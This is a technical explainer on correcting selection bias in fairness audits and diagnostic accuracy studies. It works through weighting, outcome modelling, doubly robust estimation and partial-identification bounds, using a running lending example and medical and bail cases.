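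The constraint works because selection depends only on group and outcome, so the naive TPR is correct. Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, the constrained learner finds the best classifier if group B makes up less than half the population and the best classifier misclassifies fewer than a third of people. They also assume that the best classifier approves the same share of each group and is equally accurate in both, which implies that the groups have equal repayment rates.

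Blum and Stangl note that their model is related to selective labels. But a lender chooses borrowers by their features, so the applicants it rejects who would have repaid are mostly people with low scores, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

### Tests on Adult and COMPAS

Goel and colleagues tested whether the problem extends to other data and other fairness methods, using two standard datasets. Adult contains census records with salary as the outcome, and COMPAS records whether criminal defendants in Florida reoffended within two years. The experiments are semi-synthetic, meaning the records are real but the researchers created the selection.

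Researchers trained a model to predict the favourable outcome and deleted the training records with predicted probabilities below 0.06 for Adult and 0.55 for COMPAS. They left the test data complete, trained several published fairness methods on the remaining records, and measured the gaps between groups.

| Gap between groups | Adult, full test data | Adult, censored training data | COMPAS, full test data | COMPAS, censored training data |
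|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.0725 | −0.007 | 0.061 | −0.002 |
| False negative rate | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.099 | 0.006 |
| Approval rate | −0.114 | −0.039 | −0.265 | 0.023 |

The gaps are far larger on the full test data, often by a factor of ten or more. The test data include the kinds of people whom Goel and colleagues deleted from the training data, but the test data are also new to the model. Even without any selection, a method that closes a gap on its training data will usually leave some gap on new data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from each cause. Another method, tested only on Adult, even scored slightly better on the full test data, at 0.68 against 0.63 on a scale where 1 is best.

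One experiment avoids this problem. Using a method that reweights the training records, Goel and colleagues trained one model on the censored data and another on the complete data, and tested both on the same full test set. On Adult, the TPR gap was 3 points with complete training data and 13 points in the opposite direction with censored data. On COMPAS, the gaps were 1 point and 23 points, again in opposite directions. This is much better evidence that selection causes the harm, but the experiment measures the whole effect of training on censored data, not just the effect of using the wrong error rates.

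In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) measured the same model on different sets of people. They used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them, and simulated funding decisions and defaults so that every applicant had an outcome. They then compared the average predicted risk of applicants from disadvantaged regions with that of other applicants.

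Every method tested, including one trained under a fairness constraint, showed a smaller gap among funded applicants than among all applicants. This measure is simpler than a gap in true positive rates (TPR) because it doesn't require outcomes. The fairness-constrained model was trained only on funded loans, yet its gap among all applicants was smaller than those of the models built to correct for selection. However, it was worse than those models at ranking applicants by risk.

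Coston and colleagues also point out that the COMPAS data omit defendants who stayed in jail. The "full" test set in Goel and colleagues' experiment is therefore a selected sample too.

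## Recovering the true rates when acceptance depended only on recorded features

Selectively labelled data can still contain enough information to correct the bias. The past lender in the running example accepted 60% of group B's high applicants and 10% of its low ones, and considered nothing else about them. Its naive TPR for group B is 0.90, but it can calculate the true TPR of 0.60 from its own records.

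### Two assumptions and the data they need

The calculation assumes selection on recorded features (D ⟂ Y | X, G) and overlap. Let μ(x) be the repayment rate among a group's applicants with features x. Under the first assumption, accepted applicants with those features repay at the same rate, so the lender can estimate μ(x) from its borrowers. Without overlap, some kinds of applicant are never accepted, so nobody observes whether they would repay.

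Write s(x) for the share of the group's applicants who have features x, and Ŷ(x) for the classifier's decision about them. Then

true TPR = Σ s(x)·μ(x)·Ŷ(x) / Σ s(x)·μ(x)

The numerator is the share of applicants who would repay and whom the classifier approves. The denominator is the share who would repay. The formula for the FPR is the same, with 1 − μ(x) in place of μ(x).

Borrowers' records give the lender μ(x), but not s(x). To get s(x), it needs either every applicant's features or the probability that it accepted each kind of applicant. Suppose group B's file contains only the accepted people, 4,800 high and 1,200 low. They could have come from 8,000 high and 12,000 low applicants, as in the example. But a lender that accepted 60% of 8,000 high applicants and 30% of 4,000 low ones would have the same file, and the classifier's true TPR would then be 6,000/7,333, or 0.82.

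The example illustrates Goel and colleagues' result that no method can recover the distribution of features from accepted records alone. Their Proposition 3 covers the case where group membership itself affects repayment. In that case, the lender can still learn the repayment rates from its borrowers, but it has to estimate μ(x) separately for each group. These results don't require the past lender to have been fair, so the corrections below also work on a prejudiced lender's records.

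### Weighting the accepted applicants

Inverse-probability weighting weights each accepted person by one divided by the probability of accepting someone with the same recorded features. In group B, each accepted borrower with a high feature counts as 1/0.6 people, and each with a low feature counts as 1/0.1 = 10. The 3,600 accepted repayers with a high feature therefore count as 3,600/0.6 = 6,000, and the 400 with a low feature count as 400/0.1 = 4,000. The 1,200 accepted non-repayers with a high feature count as 1,200/0.6 = 2,000, and the 800 with a low feature count as 800/0.1 = 8,000. The estimated TPR is 6,000/10,000 = 0.60 and the estimated FPR is 2,000/10,000 = 0.20, which match the true rates.

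Under the first assumption, a low applicant who would repay had the same 10% chance of acceptance as one who would not, so a single weight restores both columns of the table. If loan officers had been able to tell who would repay, the two kinds of applicant would have needed different weights, and we could not have calculated those weights from the file.

Proposition 6 of Kallus and Zhou gives the general formula. It applies to any classifier that uses only X and G, possibly with some added randomness:

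true TPR = (total weight of accepted repayers whom the classifier approves) / (total weight of all accepted repayers)

The weight of a person with features x in group g is

w(x, g) = P(in the target population | x, g) / P(accepted | x, g)

When the target population is everyone who applied, the numerator is 1 and the weight is the one used above. Multiplying all the weights in a group by the same number doesn't change the group's estimated rates, because the number cancels. A lender can therefore correct group B's rates knowing only that it was six times as likely to accept a high applicant as a low one in that group.

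How the analyst estimates the weights depends on whether the data include refused applicants' features. If they do, Kallus and Zhou suggest fitting a model, such as a logistic regression, to predict who was accepted. If the data cover only accepted people, the analyst needs a second sample from the target population, which need not include outcomes, and compares how common each combination of features is in the two samples. In Kallus and Zhou's simulated loan data, the naive method of equalising TPRs set too high a threshold for the underprivileged group at every setting they tried, compared with the thresholds from the full population or the weighted data.

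### Modelling the outcome

The second estimator uses the formula for the true TPR directly. The lender fits a repayment model to data on its borrowers, applies it to every applicant, accepted or refused, and divides the average of Ŷ·μ(X) by the average of μ(X).

In group B, 3,600 of the 4,800 high borrowers repaid, so μ is 0.75 for high applicants. For low applicants, μ is 400/1,200, or a third. Applying these rates to all 8,000 high and 12,000 low applicants gives 6,000 and 4,000 expected repayers, so the TPR is again 0.60.

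The two methods agree exactly here because 3,600 divided by 4,800/8,000 is the same as 8,000 times 3,600/4,800. Their estimates differ when there are too many features to count each combination separately, because weighting then depends on a model of how the lender decided, and outcome modelling on a model of who repays. A lender with a written policy may know very well how it decided, but one that made decisions case by case might find repayment easier to model.

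Credit analysts have long used methods of this kind under the name "reject inference". Coston and colleagues list reweighing and extrapolation among them, and chose extrapolation, predicting the outcomes of refused applicants from those of accepted ones. They wanted to find the model with the smallest gap between groups, measured over all applicants, among those about as accurate as a lender's current model. They report that extrapolation can reach smaller gaps than reweighing. However, their theoretical guarantees rest on the assumption that the true repayment rates μ(x) are known.

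### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimator uses both models and needs only one of them to be right. Let μ̂ be the modelled repayment rate and ê the modelled acceptance probability. In both averages of the outcome-modelling estimator, replace μ(X) with

μ̂(X) + (D / ê(X)) × (Y − μ̂(X))

For refused applicants, D is 0, so only the prediction remains. For accepted applicants, the second term adds the prediction's error, weighted to represent similar applicants the lender refused.

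Suppose the repayment model wrongly predicts that half of group B's 12,000 low applicants would repay, or 6,000 people. Among the 1,200 who were accepted, it predicts 600 repayers, but only 400 repaid, an excess of 200. Since one in ten was accepted, each accepted applicant counts ten times, which makes the excess 2,000. Subtracting that from 6,000 leaves 4,000, the true number.

Now suppose that the repayment model is right and the acceptance model is wrong. The predictions match the borrowers' outcomes on average, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are. In general, if e is the true acceptance probability, the average error for people with given features is

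(μ̂ − μ) × (1 − e/ê)

which is zero if either model is right.

| What the models say about group B's low applicants | Outcome modelling | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (a third repay, 10% accepted) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half repay, 10% accepted | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A third repay, 20% accepted | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Half repay, 20% accepted | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

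With both models wrong, the combined estimate is closest to 0.60 only by luck. If the acceptance model had predicted 2% instead of 20%, the correction would have been 200 × 50 = 10,000 people, and the estimated number of low repayers would have been minus 4,000.

Because the two models' errors are multiplied together, the analyst can also use flexible machine learning models, whose errors shrink slowly and would normally dominate the estimate. If each model's error shrinks a little faster than the fourth root of the sample size grows, the product shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error. At 10,000 records, for example, two errors of around 0.1 multiply to about 0.01. *Beyond the Training Distribution* uses this to justify standard confidence intervals, provided the analyst fits the models on different records from those used for the estimate.

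Double robustness protects only against poor models. If loan officers used information missing from the file, even a perfect model of repayment among borrowers gives the wrong rates for refused applicants, and there is no correct model to use instead.

### The medical version

Begg and Greenes's correction for verification bias is the same method with the test result as the only recorded feature. The analyst finds the share who were ill among patients who tested positive and had the definitive examination, applies that share to all patients who tested positive, and then does the same for patients who tested negative. In the cancer screening example, this lowered the estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57%.

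El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, applied it to a test in which doctors draw cells from a breast lump with a thin needle. Their data cover 1,820 tumours seen at a French cancer centre, and the definitive examination is histology, the study of a tissue sample. Leaving out unclear and insufficient test results, the counts were:

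| Needle test | Histology found cancer | Histology found no cancer | No histology | Cancers the correction adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 803 | 1 | 38 | 38 |
| Negative | 24 | 115 | 632 | 109 |

Sensitivity is 97% (803/827) among tumours with histology and 86% (841/974) with the added cancers. Specificity hardly changes, from 99.1% (115/116) to 99.8% (638/639).

Follow-up scans cast doubt on the corrected figure. Of the 632 tumours with a negative test and no histology, 472 had follow-up scans over 18 months, which found one cancer. The correction treats 17% of those 472, or about 82, as cancers. If follow-up detects about 85% of cancers, as El Chamieh and colleagues assumed, the scans should have found around 70.

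The most likely explanation is that the first assumption failed. Doctors ordered histology when a physical examination, a scan or the needle test looked suspicious, so among women with a negative needle test, those who had histology were probably at higher risk than those who did not. El Chamieh and colleagues also tried multiple imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes with random draws from a model, repeats this many times and averages the results. Their model included the scan category, the patient's age and the size of the tumour, but the estimated sensitivity was still 87%. The true value may well be closer to the naive 97% than to either corrected figure.

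In a prostate cancer study, the correction mostly affects specificity. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA blood test. Any man with at least one positive result was offered a biopsy. X is the combination of the three results, so the correction is made separately within eight groups of patients instead of two.

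| | Naive sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity | Naive specificity | Corrected specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 88% | 88% | 51% | 79% |
| Ultrasound | 56% | 56% | 49% | 78% |
| PSA | 38% | 36% | 81% | 92% |

Most of the men without a biopsy had three negative results, and the correction treats all of those men as free of significant cancer. This raises specificity and leaves sensitivity unchanged. Only one of the 221 men with three negative results had a biopsy. He had it because software reading his MRI scan had flagged something that the radiologist had not. He did not have significant cancer, so the method assumes that the other 220 didn't either. If he had, the method would have counted all 221 as cancers, and the corrected sensitivity of MRI would have been about 7%.

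### When a few people stand for many

Each low borrower in group B counts as ten applicants. This matters little in the full example, which has 400 accepted low repayers. An audit of 200 group B applicants would have only about 4, and 36 high ones. The expected estimate is still 60/(60 + 40), or 0.60, but it would be 0.67 with 3 low repayers and 0.55 with 5, so one borrower moves the result by 5 to 7 points.

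Kish's effective sample size, which accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights, leads to the same conclusion. The 4,000 labelled repayers in group B give about as much precision as 2,000 equally weighted ones, while the 6,400 in group A give about as much as 5,700. The correction is therefore less precise for the group that the past lender treated more harshly, which is usually the group the audit is about.

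Errors in the acceptance probabilities also matter more when those probabilities are small. If the lender believes it accepted 5% of low applicants when it actually accepted 10%, the estimated TPR falls from 0.60 to 0.43. An equal error of five percentage points for high applicants, 55% instead of the actual 60%, raises the estimate only to 0.62.

Medical researchers run into this whenever few patients with a negative test have the definitive examination. In the cancer screening example, 40 such patients had a biopsy, and 5 of them turned out to be ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* recalculates the corrected sensitivity for other values of that 5:

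| Ill patients among the 40 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

The same paper reports simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which the test had a true AUC of 0.75 and about 10% had the definitive examination, mostly those with high test results. Over 2,000 repetitions the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the method had little bias. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, which is about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had the examination. Only 77% of the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Examining more people didn't necessarily improve this coverage, which fell to 67% when 60% of people had the examination but almost nobody with a low test result did.

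Published studies show how much depends on these few patients. One study of a self-collected swab for cervical cancer found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that to about 70%. The estimate was much steadier in a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, where any number from 25 to 40 would have given a sensitivity between 62% and 68%.

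The problem gets worse when researchers correct each patient group separately, as a fairness audit has to do. A study of PSA screening reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. Few of the men in this age group with the lowest PSA levels had a biopsy, and the study found no cancers among them. Finding one would have reduced the AUC to about 0.78. An auditor's comparison of younger and older men could therefore have depended on the result of a single biopsy.

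Analysts often cap large weights to keep estimates stable. Kallus and Zhou, for example, capped them at 10 in their stop-and-frisk analysis. But a cap reintroduces part of the bias. With a cap of 5, group B's 400 low repayers would count as 2,000 people, and the estimated TPR would be 0.75.

Weighting cannot correct the bias under a strict cut-off, because no applicants below the cut-off were accepted and so there are none to weight. If the past lender had refused every low applicant in group B, the classifier would approve every borrower in that group, and the weighted TPR would be 1, the same as the naive one. Outcome modelling would still give an estimate, but only by assuming that a pattern seen among high applicants continues among people unlike any borrower. That assumption could not be checked using the accepted records.

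De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argued in 2018 that standard corrections often fail for this reason, even when the file records everything the decision-makers knew. They proposed treating experts' consistent refusal of a certain kind of case as evidence about the outcome, and adding such cases to the data as negatives. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the added outcomes will reflect it. Recording all 12,000 low applicants in group B as non-payers, for example, would give a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.14, when the true rates are 0.60 and 0.20.

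A lender can avoid the problem by leaving some decisions to chance. Liu and colleagues describe a rule that assigns each applicant an acceptance probability based on recorded features and then draws a random number to decide. If every probability is above zero, both assumptions hold by design, and the lender knows the exact weights.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Many analysts take the simpler route of predicting each refused applicant's outcome, adding the predictions to the file and calculating error rates as if the file were complete. The results depend heavily on how they fill in the outcomes. If an analyst gives each refused applicant in group B the more likely outcome, all 3,200 refused high applicants become repayers and all 10,800 refused low ones become non-payers. The classifier's TPR on the completed file is then 6,800/7,200, or 0.94, a worse estimate than the naive 0.90,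 even though the predicted probabilities are exactly right. Drawing each outcome at random with the predicted probability, as Valdrighi and colleagues do, gives 0.60 on average.

Valdrighi and colleagues also work out what happens when the predictions are wrong. For each group, let r be the share of applicants refused and ε the average prediction error among them, meaning the predicted repayment rate minus the actual one. Outcomes for accepted people are known, so all the error comes from the refused, and their Theorem 3.2 says that

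estimated repayment share = true repayment share + r·ε

The past lender refused 44% of group A and 70% of group B. If the predicted repayment rates are 10 points too high for refused applicants in both groups, the estimated repayment shares are 4.4 points too high for group A and 7 points too high for group B. The same prediction error in both groups therefore creates a 2.6-point gap between groups with identical repayment shares. The estimated accuracy of the lender's decisions is 4.4 and 7 points too low, because a refusal counts as correct when the applicant would not have repaid.

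For the TPR of the lender's own decisions, the error enters as a ratio. The number of accepted repayers is known, and only the total number of repayers is estimated, so

estimated TPR = true TPR × (1 − r·ε/φ)

where φ is the estimated repayment share. The past lender's true TPRs were 0.64 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Suppose the predictions are right for group A but 20 points too low for the people refused in group B. Then r·ε is −0.14, φ is 0.36, and group B's estimated TPR is 0.56. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 8, because the predictions have written off many of the good applicants whom the lender refused.

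The theorem covers the case where the policy being evaluated is the one that decided whom to accept. A new classifier would also approve some of the applicants that policy refused, so its numerator would include predicted outcomes too. Errors in the numerator could offset the errors in the denominator or add to them.

Nobody can observe ε directly, since it concerns people without outcomes. Under the two assumptions, the lender can estimate it from its borrowers' prediction errors by giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the people it refused. Valdrighi and colleagues use this estimate to derive an upper bound on the true gap. The bound loosens as refused and accepted applicants become less alike. They reduce the weights by pooling borrowers accepted under any past policy. For instance, someone with a 10% chance of acceptance under each of five policies has a 41% chance of acceptance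 under at least one.

Valdrighi and colleagues then trained a lending policy with penalties on both the estimated gap and large weights. In a simulation where repaying raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, the policy's true TPR gap averaged 3 points over time. Four other methods, given outcomes only for the people they accepted, had gaps of 30 to 41 points. A version of one of them given every outcome had a gap of 5 points. The new policy earned roughly 60% less than the four, but more than the version given every outcome. The researchers attribute the second difference to the new policy's higher acceptance rate, since it accepted riskier applicants to keep the accepted and refused populations similar.

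### New populations and new models

So far the target has been the lender's own applicants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* covers a model used in a new place, such as a hospital whose patients differ from those in the data. It assumes selection on recorded features and overlap in the original hospital. It also assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk in both hospitals, and that no kind of patient common in the new hospital is extremely rare in the old one. The estimator is doubly robust in form, with weights that correct for both who was tested and the difference between the hospitals.

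The new estimator was tested on records from a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. A model was trained at one hospital, and its average error was estimated at three others, which differed in their patients' age and ethnicity. The main test used simulated outcomes, so that the true error was known, and made outcomes scarcer for older patients, who were at higher risk. The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its advantage in total error was less clear. At two hospitals a method that corrected only one of the two problems did about as well, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

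The true error was unknown for the real laboratory results, but the estimates differed enough to matter. For a blood marker of heart strain, the model's error at two of the new hospitals appeared much lower when the analysis ignored the change of hospital.

Liu and colleagues instead ask a regulator's question, whether any other algorithm would be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in one of these respects. In their main version, they assume that, given the features, acceptance is unrelated to both the outcome and the group. The lender in the running example violates the second part, since it treated high applicants in A and B differently. But they note that if the weights take account of group, a weaker assumption is enough, which is selection on recorded features as defined here. Under that assumption and overlap, weighting recovers each group's average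 loss for every possible algorithm, and therefore the full set of best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They also derive a test of whether a better alternative exists, and prove that in large samples it gives false alarms no more often than its stated rate. The October 2026 draft contains no applications to real data.

Both papers estimate average losses, but an auditor can use the same methods to estimate error rates. A group's TPR is the share of its members who would repay and are approved, divided by the share who would repay. Each share is the average of a suitably chosen loss function, so the auditor can estimate the two separately and divide.

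*Beyond the Training Distribution* also breaks each assumption in simulated data. Its estimator stayed unbiased when labels were scarce at one extreme of the feature range. When an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and who received a label, every method became biased, and the bias grew with the strength of that variable's effect. The paper notes that the data can partly reveal a lack of overlap but can't directly show whether selection depended on something unrecorded.

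## When the past decision used information that was not recorded

A judge at a bail hearing can see whether the defendant's family has come to court. Goel and colleagues, using an example from Lakkaraju's work on selective labels, point out that the family's presence may also affect what the defendant does after release, but isn't recorded in the court's data. It is therefore an example of U, unrecorded information that affects both the past decision and the outcome.

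Suppose 100 defendants in one group have identical records, and half have family in court. Y = 1 means the defendant would return for trial if released.

| | Family in court | No family in court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would return | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Released by the judge | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Released, and would return | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Jailed, but would have returned | 4 | 14 | 18 |

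Of the 60 released defendants, 42 return, or 70%. Of the 40 jailed ones, 18 would have returned, or 45%. Inverse-probability weighting counts each released defendant as 100/60 people, so it estimates that 70 of the 100 would return, when only 60 would. The right weights are 1/0.9 for released defendants with family in court and 1/0.3 for the others, but the file doesn't record which defendants had family there. A model of the outcome fitted to the released defendants also predicts 70%, so a doubly robust estimate is wrong too.

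Weighting can make the estimate worse. In the earlier example, group A's loan officers were good at spotting bad risks in unrecorded interviews, and the true TPR was 0.68. The weighted estimate still converges to 0.60, which is further from the truth than the naive estimate of 0.75.

### Two graphs that differ by one arrow

Unrecorded information does no harm if it affects the outcome only through recorded features. Suppose a loan officer hears in an interview that an applicant has moved to a better-paid job. If the new job affects repayment only by raising income, and income is in the file, the path between the past decision and the outcome is

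D ← U → X → Y

Conditioning on X blocks this path. Accepted and refused applicants with the same income then repay at the same rate. Weighting on recorded features therefore works if the lender kept the features of the people it refused.

If the new job is also more secure, it affects repayment directly, which adds the path D ← U → Y. U is then a common cause that nobody can condition on, because it isn't in the file. Goel and colleagues compare these two graphs in their Proposition 4. The accepted records are enough to estimate the chance of the outcome given the features and the group under the first graph, but no estimator can recover it under the second. They find the same contrast when a human decides with the help of an algorithm's recommendation.

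An analyst who relies on the first graph has to argue that the recorded features capture everything relevant that the decision-maker learned, which is hard to believe for most interviews and bail hearings.

### Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs

The heart study by Schubert and colleagues shows that unrecorded information can badly mislead a model. Their models use only an ECG, while doctors also consider symptoms and blood tests when deciding whom to send for catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. In this study, Y = 1 means disease.

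Disease that leaves no trace on the ECG is therefore overrepresented among tested patients with normal-looking ECGs, and untested patients show the opposite pattern. For patients with ECG x, let a(x) be the chance that doctors test someone with hidden disease, and b(x) the chance that they test someone without it. Among tested patients, the odds of hidden disease are the overall odds times a(x)/b(x). For the others, Bayes' rule gives

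odds of hidden disease among untested patients = overall odds × (1 − a(x)) / (1 − b(x))

If symptoms prompt testing, a(x) is larger than b(x), so hidden disease is less common than average among untested patients.

In the paper's simulation, 70% of cases are hidden. When doctors target their testing fully, its stated probabilities imply the following:

| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
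| Hidden disease, all patients | 32% | 32% |
| Hidden disease, tested patients | 74% | 32% |
| Hidden disease, untested patients | 9% | 32% |
| Any disease, tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Any disease, untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that exactly matches the risks among tested patients therefore assigns a higher risk to a normal ECG than to an abnormal one, although among untested patients a normal ECG carries a much lower risk. Even with no sampling error, the model's AUC among untested patients is 0.38, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

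The reversal requires both hidden disease and selective testing. With 70% of cases hidden, the AUC drops below 0.5 when the testing policy is about 60% of the way from random to fully targeted. With fully targeted testing, it drops below 0.5 once 35% to 40% of cases are hidden.

Schubert and colleagues also tried weighting, this time on samples of 30,000 simulated patients. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUC at 0.378, the same as without weighting. Patients with the same ECG get the same weight, so the disease rate among them doesn't change. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depend on the symptoms, raised the AUC to 0.638.

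The real data come from an emergency department and include 2,437 visits followed by catheterization and 65,854 followed by neither catheterization nor a stress test. The three models trained on catheterized patients had AUCs of about 0.75 among those patients and below 0.5 among untested ones. But the outcome for untested patients was a proxy, major cardiac events within 30 days. Missed disease doesn't always lead to such an event, and these events also have other causes. With death within 30 days as the outcome, the AUCs among untested patients were still only 0.387 to 0.442.

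The paper's model for unstable angina can be compared across the two groups on the same outcome, cardiac events within 30 days. Its AUC was low in both, at 0.310 among untested patients and 0.402 among catheterized patients, so the change of outcome may explain part of the fall in the main results. This comparison is also imperfect, because catheterized patients often received treatment that affects their later risk.

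Models trained on types of heart attack that show more clearly on an ECG did much better, with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. Schubert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an outcome that the model's inputs can reveal. A lender has less freedom to do that because repayment is the outcome it cares about.

### Giving the unseen outcomes their extreme values

Even if an analyst assumes nothing about the refused applicants, the data in the file limit the true error rates to a range. Manski and other economists developed the approach of reporting this range instead of a single estimate.

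The TPR is lowest if every refused applicant whom the classifier rejects would have repaid and none of those it approves would have. It is highest in the opposite case. The lender refused 1,600 high applicants and 7,200 low ones in group A, so the limits for that group are

lowest TPR = 4,800 / (4,800 + 1,600 + 7,200) = 0.35

highest TPR = (4,800 + 1,600) / (4,800 + 1,600 + 1,600) = 0.80

| | TPR | FPR |
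|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
| Group B | 0.24 to 0.94 | 0.09 to 0.85 |

The ranges are wider for group B because the lender refused 70% of applicants in group B, compared with 44% in group A. The TPR could be anywhere from 59 points higher in group B to 56 points higher in group A. The naive TPR always lies inside its range, because it would be correct if none of the refused applicants would have repaid.

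The assumptions that produce group A's lowest TPR, 0.35, also produce its highest FPR, 0.50, while the assumptions that produce a TPR of 0.80 produce an FPR of 0.13. So the classifier might be quite good for group A, or it might approve bad risks more often than good ones.

More data collected under the same policy would not narrow these ranges. With ten times as many applicants, every count would be ten times larger and the limits would stay the same. A larger sample only makes the estimates of the limits more precise. The ranges would shrink if the lender accepted more people or learned more about those it refused. They would be wider if it had discarded the refused applicants' features, because it would not know which of them the classifier approves. If it knew only how many people it had refused, it could place the TPR between 0.32 and 0.89 in group A and between 0.20 and 0.98 in group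 B.

Fawkes and colleagues designed their sensitivity analysis for an auditor who, as here, sees only the group, the outcome and the classifier's decision. The auditor draws a causal graph of how people came to be in the data and chooses a sensitivity parameter, which for selection bias is the share of the population that is missing. A solver then looks for the smallest and largest fairness gaps possible under causal models that fit both the graph and the data. It gives valid limits even if it stops before finding the exact ones. The auditor can repeat the search for larger missing shares, or add knowledge that narrows the limits, such as the classifier's decisions for the missing people.

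Fawkes and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmark datasets and found that small amounts of bias could make a fairness measurement meaningless. In one test on the Adult census data, they allowed up to 5% of people to be missing and up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong. The largest possible violation of equalized odds then reached the measure's maximum. This can happen because the missing people may all belong to one group and have the same outcome. If only 4% of the population are recorded with that group and outcome, a missing 5% would outnumber them. These are worst cases, and Fawkes and colleagues say that auditors need assumptions specific to the setting to get useful results. They recommend starting with as few as possible, so that it is clear which assumption produces the result.

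### Limiting how different the refused applicants can be

The extremes are implausible. For group A's TPR to be 0.35, every refused applicant with a low feature value would have to repay and every one with a high value would have to default. Suppose instead that refused applicants would repay at least half as often as accepted applicants with the same feature value, but no more often. Accepted applicants repay 75% of the time if the value is high and 33% if it is low, so refused applicants would repay 37.5% to 75% of the time if it is high and 17% to 33% if it is low.

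| | No assumption | Between half and the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, TPR | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| Group B, TPR | 0.24 to 0.94 | 0.55 to 0.73 |

This rules out both naive rates, 0.75 and 0.90. But we still don't know which group is ahead, since group B could be 16 points ahead or 14 points behind. Much of that uncertainty comes from letting the refused applicants' disadvantage vary freely between groups and features. If refused applicants repaid at the same fraction of the accepted rate across all groups and features, and that fraction were between half and one, the gap would be between 0 and 3 points in group B's favour.

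The same assumption does determine the sign of the gap for the past lender's own decisions. The lender's TPR is between 0.64 and 0.78 in group A and between 0.40 and 0.57 in group B, so the share of good applicants the lender approved was at least 7 percentage points higher in group A.

Such an assumption is easier to judge when restated in terms of what the loan officers did. If refused applicants repay at half the accepted rate, the officers accepted good applicants between 1.4 and 2.2 times as often as bad ones with the same group and feature. Setting the upper limit at the full accepted rate assumes that officers did no worse than chance at telling good applicants from bad. An officer who turned away good applicants because of their accents could violate that assumption.

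Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. In the notation used here, they define

δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, x) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x)

which is the difference in outcome between refused and accepted people with the same features. The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for δ(x). Setting both to zero gives selection on recorded features, and letting δ(x) take any possible value gives the worst-case range. In between, the analyst can limit the refused applicants' rate to some multiple of the accepted rate, as in the example.

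The bound depends on which outcome the multiple applies to. Rambachan and colleagues code default as 1, so their multiple applies to default. If 2% of accepted borrowers default, assuming that refused applicants would default at most twice as often caps their default rate at 4%. Assuming instead that they would repay at least half as often caps it at 51%, because half of the 98% repayment rate is 49%.

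The limits can also come from a proxy outcome, such as whether the applicant repaid a credit card from another lender. This assumes that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often among refused and accepted applicants with the same features. Suppose it matches for 90% of accepted applicants, and 30% of refused applicants repaid their cards. Then between 20% and 40% of refused applicants would have repaid the loan.

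Finding the limits for a TPR requires optimisation, because the unseen outcomes affect both its numerator and its denominator. Rambachan and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true limits if the models of acceptance and repayment are good enough. In one of their simulations, the estimated range for the TPR was 0.504 to 0.545 with 500 records and 0.504 to 0.544 with 2,500. The fivefold increase in data more than halved the random variation in each limit but barely changed the width of the range.

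They applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded about a third of them. Some of the missing outcomes belong to people the bank approved but who did not take the loan, perhaps because they had a better offer from another lender, which the applicant would know about but the data would not record. If the unfunded applications are as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, the AUC of a benchmark credit score is 0.637. If they are up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

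For a comparison between groups, the method gives a breakdown point, the smallest departure from selection on recorded features that could account for the gap. The score's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only when unfunded applicants may be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. This result is for squared error, not the TPR, and it depends heavily on the choice of measure. The two groups' AUCs were close, at 0.616 and 0.603, and their ranges already overlapped at a multiple of 1.25.

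Sometimes the data support a definite conclusion without any assumption about whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a classifier rejects 100 applicants who have the same features. The lender had accepted 60 of them, of whom 55 repaid. Rejecting all 100 is therefore wrong for at least 55 of them. Approving all 100 would make fewer mistakes, because it is wrong for at most 45, the 5 who defaulted and the 40 the lender refused.

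Liu and colleagues extend this argument to whole algorithms, to test whether a better alternative to an existing one exists. They fill in each missing outcome so that the existing algorithm was right about that person, which makes it as hard to beat as possible. If another algorithm still beats it, a better alternative exists whatever the true outcomes are. They also prove that one specific replacement would then be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, again whatever the true outcomes are.

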